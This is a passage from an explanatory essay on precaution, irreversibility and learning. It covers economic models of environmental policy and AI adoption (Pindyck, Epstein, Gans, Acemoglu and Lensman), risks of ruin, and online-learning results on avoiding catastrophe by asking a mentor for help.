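| Damage is $0 or $40 a ton | $1.330 billion | $0.824 billion | Wait |
| Both changes | $1.330 billion | $0.989 billion | Wait |

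The second row shows the usual argument for precaution, that the government should act sooner if the pollution lasts longer. The third row is more surprising. The average damage is still $20 a ton, but greater uncertainty about it makes waiting more attractive. If the damage turns out to be $40, the government will adopt the policy in ten years anyway. If it turns out to be zero, a government that acted today will have spent $2 billion on stopping something harmless. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle" because the added value of waiting comes entirely from the case where the pollutant turns out to do little harm.

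Greater uncertainty is therefore not always a reason for more protection, even when the damage is long-lasting. But the model assumes that damage rises in proportion to pollution. If ten more years of emissions could push a lake or an ice sheet past a threshold, the expected damage from waiting would be much higher.

The case for acting now is also stronger if the policy can be reversed. Pindyck considers a government that can repeal the policy after ten years and recover part of the cost, perhaps because some of the spending was due later and could be cancelled. With the original figures, acting now becomes the better choice if the government could recover more than about 75 percent of the $2 billion. A restriction that is cheap to undo can therefore be worth trying even when the evidence is weak, for the same reason that the town in the earlier example should develop its wood if restoring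 it would be cheap.

### Whether the prospect of learning calls for more restraint

Economists call it the irreversibility effect when the prospect of learning moves today's choice towards the more flexible option. Arrow and Fisher's result covered choices between developing a piece of land and leaving it alone. The same lesson may not hold for climate policy, because governments can cut emissions by any amount and the damage doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the emissions. Expecting better climate science therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a government should cut emissions more today to keep its options open.

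The economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that this doesn't always follow. His condition compares how much future harm one more ton emitted today would do in two cases. In the first, a later government has learned nothing and is still unsure how dangerous warming is. In the second, it has learned a lot and is nearly certain one way or the other. In both cases, the government responds as well as it can given what it then believes.

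Suppose that an extra ton today would do $25 of harm if the later government still thought there was a 50 percent chance that warming was dangerous. The ton would do no harm if that government knew warming was harmless, and $60 of harm if it knew warming was dangerous. With learning, the average harm is $30, which is more than $25, so the prospect of learning is a reason to emit less now. But if a government that knew of the danger could respond well enough to limit the harm to $40, the average would be $20, and the prospect of learning would be a reason to emit more.

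Epstein's theorem states this for all possible beliefs. If better information always raises the average harm of an extra ton, today's emissions should be lower. If it always lowers the average harm, they should be higher. If the direction varies, the theorem doesn't determine whether emissions should be higher or lower.

That last case turned out to include climate change. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, and derived a separate condition under which the irreversibility effect holds. In a working paper with the same title, they also added uncertainty and learning to an existing empirical model of warming. For most of the values they tried, a government that expected to learn more about the damage should cut emissions less today than one that expected to learn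 nothing.

A government that will be better informed later may have less need to make deep cuts now as insurance, because it can make them later if the news is bad. Carbon dioxide already in the air is hard to remove, but this limits the later government only if it would want to go below zero emissions. Otherwise, it can compensate for the extra tons by emitting less.

The result concerns only the effect of expecting to learn. It undermines the common argument that expecting better science is itself a reason to cut emissions more today. The known and expected damage from climate change could still justify large cuts without any option value.

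Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) defended the irreversibility effect in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*. They first pointed out that Epstein's condition is sufficient for the effect, so the effect may still hold when the condition is not met. Other economists had proposed conditions that they thought were both necessary and sufficient, but Narain and colleagues showed that these, too, were only sufficient. In one case, they slightly changed a numerical example that had seemed to show that a condition was necessary, and the effect then held even though the condition still failed.

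They also argued that economists had sometimes misidentified the flexible option. Epstein had studied a firm that must choose the size of its factory before it knows the price of its products. Later it can change the number of workers but not the size of the factory. Epstein found that the prospect of learning the price led the firm to build a larger factory in some cases and a smaller one in others, and took this as evidence against the effect. Narain and colleagues replied that neither size is always more flexible. A small factory allows a wider range of output if workers can easily replace machines, because the firm can hire more people when prices are high; otherwise, a large factory does. In both cases, the prospect of learning moves the firm towards the more flexible factory.

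That leaves two genuine exceptions. One requires benefits to follow an odd mathematical pattern, which is unlikely in practice. The other arises when someone must decide how much to save before learning what return the savings will earn. Saving more keeps more choices open, but people who strongly prefer steady consumption from year to year may save less when they expect to learn. Economists call this preference a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution. When Narain and colleagues separated it from risk aversion in simulations, they found that the preference caused the exception and risk aversion did not. In *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (2005), they added that the effect holds whenever information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility.

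Narain and colleagues considered the second exception a special case. It may matter more for climate policy than they suggest, because the elasticity is low in some widely used climate models. In the 2013 version of William Nordhaus's DICE model, for example, it was about 0.7, and the exception can arise when it is below 1. Their paper didn't rework Ulph and Ulph's model, so that model's result still holds for the values it covered.

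Anyone who argues for a policy because it preserves flexibility must first establish which choice is the flexible one. For greenhouse gases, either choice could qualify, because cutting emissions now preserves the option of a cooler climate, while delaying the cuts preserves the option of spending the money on something else. Calling one choice "precautionary" doesn't establish which option is worth more.

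### Permitting new technology by default

Much of the harm from a restriction may come from what it prevents, such as an invention that nobody tries. This point is central to the case for "permissionless innovation" that Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, makes in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay for the Technology Liberation Front blog. He argues that governments should generally allow people to try new technologies and business models without first asking permission. He traces a similar idea, the "proactionary principle", to the philosopher Max More.

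Thierer's main argument is that requiring proof of safety in advance interrupts learning. Engineers improve products by finding out how they fail, and firms learn to make things better and more cheaply by making them. The requirement can also restrict products for dangers that never materialize and miss real dangers that appear only in use. Thierer cites the writer J. Storrs Hall, who blames regulation for stopping this kind of learning in nuclear power and advanced aviation.

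Under his proposal, injured people could still sue, agencies could recall products, and consumer protection law would apply. He prefers these remedies to advance approval because they respond to harm that has occurred.

But these remedies work best when the harm is reversible. Thierer relies on this condition when he quotes the writer Virginia Postrel, who described mistakes as "correctable by-products of experimentation". He therefore makes an exception, allowing governments to impose the most extreme controls when the potential harms are highly probable, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life. His examples include autonomous weapons and, possibly, some police uses of algorithmic profiling. He also accepts some limits on nuclear and chemical technologies. He thinks the vast majority of AI applications fall outside this exception.

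The exception is hard to apply because Thierer connects its conditions with "or". Read literally, it would cover any irreversible harm, however small. If the harm had to be highly probable as well, the exception would leave out a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, which is the kind of risk that most worries people who favor precaution. Thierer says critics must prove their case with a risk analysis that weighs costs and benefits. That is reasonable for a product with a track record, but demanding for a new one whose worst effects nobody has been able to study.

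Thierer and the supporters of Wingspread disagree mainly about who should bear the burden of proof while the evidence is missing. Pindyck's model suggests that neither side should always bear it. The answer depends on how much of the damage would last and how much of a restriction's cost society could recover by lifting it. Thierer offers little evidence on the size of that cost and acknowledges that it is hard to quantify. Lost time is often part of it. If regulators approve a useful medicine ten years late, the approval can't help patients who died in the meantime.

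### Whether governments lift restrictions when the evidence changes

"Restrict now and relax the rules later" is good advice only if governments do relax the rules, and Thierer doubts that they will. He cites a 2017 analysis by the consulting firm Deloitte, which found that 68 percent of US federal regulations had never been updated and another 17 percent had been updated only once. These figures show that agencies seldom revisit their rules, but not how many of the rules were out of date or how many restricted something that later proved safe.

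Precautionary action can have different outcomes, as the cases of two artificial sweeteners, saccharin and cyclamate, show. American regulators moved against both because of tumors in laboratory rats, under food laws that included the Delaney Clause of 1958. The clause is close to a strong precautionary principle because it prohibits any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, regardless of its benefits.

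The FDA proposed banning saccharin in 1977. Many dieters and diabetics objected, and Congress temporarily blocked the ban but required a warning label. Researchers later found that saccharin caused bladder tumors in rats through a process that doesn't occur in people. Because of this evidence, the National Toxicology Program, a federal research body, removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens in 2000, and Congress repealed the label requirement the same year, 23 years after the FDA proposed the ban.

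The FDA moved to ban cyclamate in 1969. In 1984 its cancer committee reviewed the studies and concluded that cyclamate did not cause cancer. The National Academy of Sciences reached a similar conclusion in 1985 about cyclamate alone, but thought it might increase the effect of carcinogens. The European Union permits the sweetener, yet the American ban was still in place forty years after the academy's report.

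The remaining doubts about cyclamate may explain part of the difference, but the procedures also differed. Congress had blocked the saccharin ban only temporarily, so it had to revisit the issue whenever the deadline approached. The cyclamate ban had no expiry date, and cyclamate's manufacturer had to petition the FDA to lift it. By the 1980s other sweeteners were on the market, so few consumers had much reason to press for a decision.

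## When only use reveals the harm

Scientists kept studying cyclamate after the United States banned it. Researchers can feed a sweetener to laboratory animals whether or not shops sell it, so the evidence kept improving during the ban. Some other products can't be studied this way. Suppose a regulator fears that a new social network will make teenagers lonely. The effect depends on how millions of them behave once their friends have joined, which no laboratory can reproduce. If the regulator bans the network for ten years to find out more about the effect, it will learn little.

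Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines two ways of learning about a technology in one model: waiting and using it. Waiting delays the technology's gains, while use risks spreading something dangerous that nobody can withdraw. Companies adopting AI face a smaller version of this choice. In the model in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a company that waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about how AI would work in its own organisation, whereas a pilot would show this.

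Arrow and Fisher's case for delay assumes that we can learn by waiting. In a 1987 paper, Fisher and Hanemann found that option value stays positive under a wide range of assumptions about learning. But even then, going ahead can be the better choice, as it was in the example of the town's woodland.

### Gans's model of AI adoption

In 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the economist Joshua Gans's reply, a pause makes sense only if people can learn about the harms during it; otherwise it just postpones the benefits.

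*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) puts this argument into a two-period model. A hypothetical planner, deciding for the whole of society, chooses what share of the economy adopts AI in each period. Full adoption brings a benefit b per period, but with probability µ AI is harmful and full adoption also does damage d per period. Partial adoption reduces both in proportion. The planner multiplies second-period gains and losses by a discount factor δ, which is less than 1.

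Gans assumes that d is larger than b, so the planner would stop using AI after learning that it was harmful. If b were larger, the planner would keep using AI anyway, so the information would be useless.

The planner can learn whether AI is harmful only through use. If it is harmful, the chance of discovering this by the end of the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so adoption by half the economy gives a 50 percent chance. A planner who finds no harm becomes more confident that AI is safe. At half adoption, for example, finding no harm would lower the planner's probability that AI is harmful from µ = 0.3 to about 0.18.

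Suppose b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. If the planner could learn nothing, each period of full adoption would have an expected value of 1 − 4µ, so the planner should adopt AI only if µ is at most 0.25.

### When the planner can withdraw the technology

Now suppose that the planner can learn from use and that everyone can stop using AI without loss if it proves harmful. At µ = 0.3, full adoption has an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period, but it shows for certain whether AI is harmful. There is a 70 percent chance that AI is safe, in which case the planner keeps it for a second period and gains 1, worth 0.9 today. Otherwise, the planner withdraws it and gets nothing in the second period. Adopting is therefore worth −0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.43, so the planner should adopt AI despite the expected first-period loss, because the information gained is worth more than that loss.

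In general, full adoption is worthwhile if

b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b ≥ 0

which means that µ must be no higher than (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). With these numbers the limit is 1.9/4.9, or about 0.39. So the prospect of learning raises the highest acceptable probability of harm from 25 to 39 percent.

In this version, the best choice is always either full adoption or none. At µ = 0.3, a trial covering less than about 22 percent of the economy would be pointless, because the planner would still be too worried to continue even if nothing went wrong. Beyond that point, every extra 10 percent of adoption adds 0.02 to expected losses and 0.081 to the value of the later decision.

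### When adoption is permanent

The answer changes if whoever adopts AI in the first period has to keep it in the second. If a share x of the economy adopts first, the planner discovers harm with probability µx and can then protect only the remaining 1 − x. The planner discovers nothing if nobody uses AI, and any discovery comes too late to help if everybody does.

If the planner will go on to full adoption unless harm appears, the total value is

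(x + δ)(b − µd) + δµ(d − b) × x(1 − x)

The first part is what adoption would be worth without learning. The second is the value of learning, which is greatest when x is one half. The best share to adopt is

x = 1/2 + (b − µd) / (2δµ(d − b))

or full adoption if this comes to more than 1. With the numbers above, the planner should adopt fully only if µ is at most about 0.15. As µ rises, the best share falls, to one half at µ = 0.25 and about 41 percent at µ = 0.285. At that point even the best partial adoption is worth nothing, so above it the planner should never adopt AI.

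| Probability of harm (µ) | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Adopt fully | Adopt fully | Adopt fully |
| 0.20 | Adopt fully | Adopt fully | Adopt 69% |
| 0.28 | Don't adopt | Adopt fully | Adopt 42% |
| 0.30 | Don't adopt | Adopt fully | Don't adopt |
| 0.40 | Don't adopt | Don't adopt | Don't adopt |

At µ = 0.3, the planner should adopt the same technology everywhere if people could give it up and nowhere if they couldn't. Full adoption is worth 0.43 in the first case and −0.38 in the second. Permanent adoption on a smaller scale still loses about 0.07 at the best share, 38 percent.

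When adoption is permanent, the chance to learn from use leads an optimistic planner to adopt less AI and a pessimistic one to adopt more. At µ = 0.2, the planner would adopt AI everywhere if there were nothing to learn, but should instead keep it out of about a third of the economy so that this part can still be protected if use reveals harm. At µ = 0.28, the planner would reject AI altogether if there were nothing to learn, but should instead adopt it in 42 percent of the economy.

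Gans considers only the two extremes, but the model is easy to extend to cases in between. Suppose a share η of adopters cannot switch back, and keep µ at 0.3. The planner should then adopt fully if η is below about 0.38, partially if it is between 0.38 and 0.64, and not at all if it is above 0.64.

These thresholds come from solving the planner's problem directly, and they differ from some formulas in Gans's January 2024 draft. For reversible adoption, the draft has d − δb where its proof implies d + δb. Using the draft's formula would raise the limit from 0.39 to 0.61 and favour adoption in many cases where it produces a net loss. For permanent adoption, the draft supports partial adoption up to a µ of about 0.33, but partial adoption stops being worthwhile at 0.285. The corrections don't change the main argument. Gans's 2025 article of the same title in *Economic Policy* also concludes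 that learning by use generally favours faster adoption, and more so if adoption is reversible.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

About six months before Gans's draft, Acemoglu and Lensman made a case for delay using a different assumption about learning. The published version of their paper, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), models an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". If this happens, each sector using the new technology has a probability η of being unable to switch back.

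Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it has a chance λ of arriving each year. Every year without one makes the planner more optimistic, at the same rate whether every sector has adopted the new technology or none has.

The planner should let a sector adopt the new technology when

αQ_N − Q_O > µλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (h − α)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

Q_O and Q_N are the quality of the old and new technologies, and g_O and g_N are the rates at which they improve. The sector's output is Q_O with the old technology and αQ_N with the new one, so α measures how well the new technology suits the sector. After a disaster, using the new technology does damage of hQ_N a year. The discount rate is ρ. (Acemoglu and Lensman write the damage as δ, which here already stands for Gans's discount factor.)

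The left side is the extra output from switching today. On the right, µλ is the chance of a disaster in the coming year, and η is the chance that the sector would then be stuck. The terms in brackets are the loss from being stuck forever. The sector would give up the old technology's output, and the damage would exceed the new one's output by (h − α)Q_N a year.

If η is zero, the right side is zero. The planner should then adopt the new technology in any sector where it produces more than the old one, however likely a disaster is. The planner learns as time passes, but waiting has no benefit in a sector that can always switch back, because the planner can use the technology there in the meantime and stop if bad news arrives.

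Acemoglu and Lensman illustrated their result with an example in which a disaster has a 20 percent chance of occurring and, if it does, arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology would then be unable to switch back to the old one. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Both technologies start at the same quality, the old one improves at 2 percent a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent. They found that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves at 2.6 percent a year, but almost 60 years if it improves at 3.8 percent.

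Working through the adoption condition for particular years shows how slowly the process should begin:

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Sectors adopting (2.6% growth) | Sectors adopting (3.8% growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

If η is set to zero and the other figures stay the same, every sector should switch as soon as the new technology overtakes the old, which happens at the start. The risk of being stuck therefore accounts for the entire delay of 40 to 60 years.

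### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people should wait longer for the technology that improves faster because its damage is assumed to grow in proportion to its quality. Disinformation, for instance, does more harm when the AI system behind it writes better. If a sector is stuck with a net loss of 1 this year and the loss grows at 2.6 percent a year, the present value of the losses at a 4 percent discount rate is 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. If the loss grows at 3.8 percent, the present value is 500.

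The benefits also grow faster, but a delay loses only the earliest and smallest of them. When the growth rate is close to the discount rate, most of the technology's value lies in the distant future, so a planner who waits a few more years still gets nearly all of it. But the faster technology can be slightly ahead in the early years, as the row for year 20 shows, because it overtakes the old technology sooner.

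All this holds only when the damage in a sector exceeds the new technology's output there (h above α). If the damage is smaller, faster growth calls for earlier adoption, because the sector would eventually be better off using the new technology even after a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman add that when the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance of large damage is a reason for more delay, even if the damage is small on average. Their result therefore depends on the worst plausible harm growing along with the technology's usefulness, which is more likely for deliberate misuse than for, say, billing errors.

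In this model, private firms adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage. A tax equal to the expected damage to other people could correct this. The tax is proportional to η, so it is zero in sectors that can switch back.

### How the source of learning changes the answer

Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning", because the planner can learn about the harm without anyone using the technology. We can compare the two assumptions by putting lab learning into the two-period model. Suppose again that µ = 0.3, but that researchers have a 50 percent chance of detecting any harm by the second period whether or not people use AI.

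The planner should now wait, then adopt if the researchers have found nothing. This is worth 0.9 × (0.7 × 1 − 0.15 × 3), or 0.225. There is a 70 percent chance that AI is safe and a 15 percent chance that it is harmful and the researchers miss it. Adopting early would only add an expected loss of 0.2, or more if adoption were permanent. If use were the only way to learn, the planner should instead adopt everywhere at once if adoption is reversible, and never adopt if it is permanent.

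Research that works without deployment is therefore especially valuable when adoption is permanent. In this example, it makes a technology that would otherwise not be worth adopting worth 0.225. Gans suggests improving such research for this reason, but doubts that it can reveal every kind of harm. Economic Policy's summary goes further: without a way to learn during a pause, the only option is to push forward unless one is "really worried". In Gans's model, a 30 percent chance of harm is enough to rule out permanent adoption.

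### Which AI harms fit which model

According to Gans, laboratory learning works when a product behaves in use much as it did in testing. Regulators already rely on this for medicines, building codes and the safety of physical products. Some AI harms can be tested in the same way. Before anyone outside the company has used a model, testers can measure whether it gives dangerous medical advice or writes working attack code. For these harms, a delay can produce knowledge if someone runs the tests.

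Other harms depend on how people respond to AI and to one another. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that looks harmless in the short term but changes people's behaviour more broadly once it is in use. AI's effect on jobs also depends on what employers do with the time they save and whether new kinds of work appear. A test can show that a chatbot answers customers as well as a call center worker does, but not how many call center workers will still have jobs in five years.

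The harms of AI in schools may be both hard to detect before adoption and hard to reverse afterward. Generative AI may make it harder to assess students and so discourage them from working, but it may also give them personal tutors. Gans argues that laboratory tests can miss such effects because the effects depend on how students and teachers change their behavior. Acemoglu and Lensman use schools as their example of irreversibility, because removing chatbots from secondary education may be impossible even after it is clear that they harm learning. If both papers are right, AI in schools belongs in the last column of the table for Gans's model, where the planner should adopt it fully only if harm is unlikely.

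People may also misjudge how easily they can switch back. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares several older technologies. Governments managed to replace freon, which damaged the ozone layer, and leaded petrol, though the alternatives cost more at the time. Petrol cars were much harder to replace, even though people had known for decades that they polluted more than electric ones. Light-water reactors became the standard for civilian nuclear power after the US Navy chose them for submarines, and other designs fell behind. Switching was easier when a workable alternative existed, so a government can make a technology easier to reverse by paying for research on alternatives before anyone knows whether they will be needed.

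### Harm during the trial, late harm and missed signals

Both models assume that once people stop using a technology, its harm stops too. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, sectors that can switch back do so the moment a disaster strikes and suffer no damage. Gans's model includes damage in the first period, but none of it lasts into the second. This assumption matters in cases like leaded petrol, where drivers could switch to unleaded fuel but doing so did not help children whom lead had already harmed.

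A small change to Gans's model shows how much depends on this assumption. In the original model, reversible adoption was worth 0.43 at µ = 0.3. If 40 percent or more of the first period's damage continues through the second after everyone has stopped using AI, the trial is no longer worthwhile, even though the planner can still withdraw the technology completely.

Harm that appears late causes a different problem, because the trial looks successful while the damage builds up. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) models workers who become more productive when they use AI but may develop their own skills more slowly. A company that measured output after six months would see the higher productivity but not the slower skill development. Koh and Sanguanmoo also allow for side effects that become visible only after enough time has passed, however many people use the technology.

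Even harm that has already occurred can go unnoticed. In Gans's model, full adoption always reveals whether the technology is harmful by the end of the first period. If the probability of finding out were less than about 47 percent, full adoption at µ = 0.3 would do more harm than good on average, because the planner would too often continue with a harmful technology. Fast adoption is therefore a good way to learn only if someone is measuring the right things. If pupils' test scores fall after their school adopts a chatbot, the school can't tell whether the chatbot was responsible without comparing them with similar pupils who don't use it.

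Waiting can also be useful when the planner learns nothing from it. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that it gives people time to prepare, for example by passing laws or doing safety research. Suppose one period is long enough to build defences that halve the damage from AI, so that d falls from 4 to 2. At µ = 0.3, a planner facing permanent adoption should never adopt AI without the defences. With them, waiting and then adopting is worth 0.9 × (1 − 0.3 × 2) = 0.36, although the planner knows no more about the risk than before. Anyone who rejects a pause because nobody would learn anything from it must therefore also show that nobody would use the time to reduce the harm.

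Sometimes the need to learn from experience favours less use. *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* (Van Wijnbergen and Willems, 2012) considers people who doubt that greenhouse gases cause global warming. Either raising or cutting emissions would help to show whether they are right, but higher emissions are irreversible, so cutting them is the better experiment. Similarly, a school district where every pupil already uses a chatbot could learn about its effects by removing it from some schools.

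The assumption that most favours rapid adoption is that the chance of finding a harm equals the share of the economy using AI. If a small trial is much more informative than that, not everyone needs to take part. Suppose that trying AI in 10 percent of the economy has a 90 percent chance of revealing any harm. At µ = 0.3, the trial is then worth about 0.53 if adoption is reversible, compared with 0.43 for adopting everywhere at once. It is worth about 0.46 even if the first adopters can never switch back. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), an article for a general audience, recommends more small-scale experiments of this kind, and *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) analyses beta tests that a regulator could require before release. A small trial has this advantage only if its worst outcome is also small, so that society can still act on what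 it has learned.

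## Why trial and error fails when one mistake is final

People can learn from a trial only if they survive it. Suppose a firm tests a new process 100 times, and each test has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss the firm can recover from. On average it will suffer one loss, and it can use what it learns in later tests. If a loss would instead bankrupt the firm, its chance of getting through all 100 tests is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent.

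If each test carries a risk p of ruin, the chance of ruin over n tests is 1 − (1 − p)^n. That chance approaches certainty as n grows, however small p is. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per test, ruin becomes more likely than not after about 6,900 tests.

The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same. If it started at 1 percent and halved after every test, the firm could go on testing forever with less than a 2 percent chance of ruin. But safety has to improve quickly. If the risk fell to 0.5 percent in the second test, 0.33 percent in the third and so on, ruin would still be certain eventually, because the sum of those risks grows without limit. The firm may also have trouble telling how safe it is. Fifty tests without a disaster are weak evidence of safety, since a firm facing a constant 1 percent risk per test gets through fifty tests about 60 percent of the time.

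### A separate rule for ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues argue that society shouldn't weigh risks of ruin against benefits. They think governments should forbid any action that people suspect could irreversibly harm society as a whole or the global environment, unless scientists are nearly certain it is safe. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for smaller or more local harms.

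They argue that a government that accepts a small chance of ruin because it is a one-off will find the next such risk just as reasonable, and taking enough of these risks makes ruin nearly certain. Evidence also comes too late to help, because ruin leaves no chance to apply the lesson, and surviving a risk once doesn't show that it is safe.

They also argue that ruin is an infinite loss because it lasts forever, so any chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. This argument is weaker because it has two problems that the argument from repetition avoids. First, a loss that never ends can have a finite present value, like the loss of €1 million a year that came to €33 million at a 3 percent discount rate. Second, treating ruin as an infinite loss makes it impossible to compare two dangerous options. If doing nothing carries a 10 percent chance of ruin and acting carries a 0.1 percent chance,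 both have an infinite expected loss, although acting is plainly better.

### The objection that nothing is completely safe

The paralysis objection to strong precaution applies here too, because almost any action carries some tiny chance of ruin. Taleb and colleagues reply that their rule covers only harms that could spread through a whole system. A pedestrian who crosses the road at the wrong moment may die, but everyone else survives and can learn from the mistake. They answer worries about far-fetched chains of events, such as scratching one's nose and ending life on Earth, by pointing out that life has survived trillions of small variations over three billion years.

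On this basis they would leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary risk analysis but severely limit genetically modified crops, which can crossbreed with wild plants and spread. The distinction between local and spreading harm is useful, but crossbreeding shows only that a modified gene could travel widely, not that it would destroy anything. They dismiss the argument that such crops could reduce hunger, comparing it to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money. That comparison assumes that the crops carry a real chance of ruin, which they still need to show.

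A rule could instead ignore risks that are small enough. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proved that the two most natural ways of doing this cause problems if the rule also allows some trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary benefits.

Suppose a regulator ignores any increase in the chance of ruin smaller than 1 in a million. It would approve each of 1,000 profitable changes that add slightly less than that. Together the changes would add almost 1 in 1,000, so the regulator's preferences could be circular: it would judge each change an improvement but prefer the original situation to the final one.

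If the regulator looks at each product separately and ignores any risk below 1 in a million, it could approve 1,000 products just under that limit, with the same result. Stefánsson argues that to avoid this, the regulator would have to evaluate together every product and policy it will ever consider, which isn't feasible. It could set a limit on the total risk and let each approval use up part of it, but it would then need a numerical estimate of every risk, and those estimates are often missing.

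### Regret and recoverable errors

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in programs that learn by acting. In online learning, a program called the learner makes a long series of decisions and must perform well while it is still learning. Researchers judge it by its regret, which is the reward a reference policy would have earned minus the reward the learner earned. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, and the reference is usually the best policy available.

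A standard guarantee is that regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average regret per decision approaches zero. If regret grows with the square root, it might be 100 after 10,000 decisions and 1,000 after a million. The average falls from 0.01 to 0.001 per decision, but the total keeps rising. That is acceptable only if no single mistake does too much harm. Most algorithms with such guarantees essentially try every behaviour to see what works.

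Theorists avoid the problem of fatal mistakes in several ways. Some study only environments in which the learner can always get back to any earlier state, a property called ergodicity. Others return the learner to the start at regular intervals, as in a video game. Still others compare the learner only with the best it could still do from its present position. By that measure, a self-driving car that has crashed incurs no further regret, because no policy could do better once the car is wrecked.

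In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) calls a state that permanently destroys the learner's prospects a "trap". Kosoy points out that an algorithm with this last kind of guarantee for a wide enough range of environments will eventually enter every trap it encounters.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that a learner guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any environment a computer could simulate will end up either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it can no longer destroy itself. Such a learner can never stop trying things. It can't give up on an action after 100 failures, because nothing in its experience rules out that the 101st attempt would bring the maximum reward from then on. But if an action it keeps trying has a fixed chance of destroying it, repetition makes destruction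 certain unless the learner is incapacitated first.

The proof assumes that an agent in the real environment can never secure close to the maximum reward forever. As a child, one of the paper's three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and had to accept that he might be missing out.

### The "Heaven or Hell" problem

No learner can reliably do well when a single uninformed choice has permanent consequences. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem with two actions. One leads to a high reward forever and the other to a low reward forever, and the learner has no information about which is which.

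Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per round and Hell gives 0. A learner that picks the first of the two actions with probability q goes to Hell with probability 1 − q if that action is the good one, and q if it is the bad one. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more. So for any learner there is a version of the problem in which its expected regret over 1,000 rounds is about 500 or more, and this regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

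Adding a safe third action wouldn't help. If the learner could stay where it was and receive a reward of 0.3 a round, it would get 0.7 less each round than in Heaven and learn nothing about the other two actions. A cleverer algorithm can't solve the problem either. The only experiment that would supply the missing information is the fatal one, so the learner has to get that information from prior knowledge or from somebody else.

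### Asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can ask a mentor for help, such as a human driver sitting in a self-driving car. In each round, the learner sees a situation and either acts on its own or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff for the round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of surviving every round. The learner never observes these payoffs, because in practice people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

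Regret here is the mentor's chance of survival minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues want total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, because small risks can add up to certain ruin even when the average risk falls towards zero. They also want the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to approach zero, so that the learner gradually becomes self-sufficient.

Local generalization is the assumption that experience carries over between similar situations. Under this assumption, if the learner applies the mentor's advice about one situation to another, the extra risk is at most a constant L multiplied by the distance between the two situations.

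Their first result is that, even with this assumption, a learner whose rate of asking the mentor for help approaches zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, although the mentor could have avoided one with certainty.

The proof divides a line of possible situations into short sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one doesn't help the learner predict the safe action in the next section. If there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and the learner asks 1,000 questions, it asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrongly half the time there. If L is 1, each wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But the learner will take about 450,000 wrong actions, and its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

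The result changes if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. In the example, the safe action can switch 10,000 times along the line, so the learner has to discover each answer separately. If the mentor instead brakes whenever the car in front is closer than a certain distance, the learner needs to find only that distance. For policies that a learner could learn if mistakes were harmless, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking the mentor both go to zero.

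### How the learner decides when to ask

The algorithm starts with a collection of candidate policies and gives each a weight. At random moments it asks the mentor what to do, then lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently. In other rounds it picks a candidate at random, favouring those with more weight, and checks whether the mentor has ever chosen that candidate's recommended action in a similar situation. If so, it takes the action, and otherwise it asks the mentor.

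Learning from the mentor limits the number of wrong actions, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the danger of each one. Suppose the learner makes 200 mistakes over a long series, but acts by itself only when the mentor has chosen the same action in a situation within a distance of 0.00001 of the current one. If L is 1, the mistakes together add at most 0.2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. A stricter test of familiarity makes each mistake safer but leads to more questions. The algorithm uses a stricter test for longer series, at a rate that lets both the regret and the share of situations in which it asks shrink.

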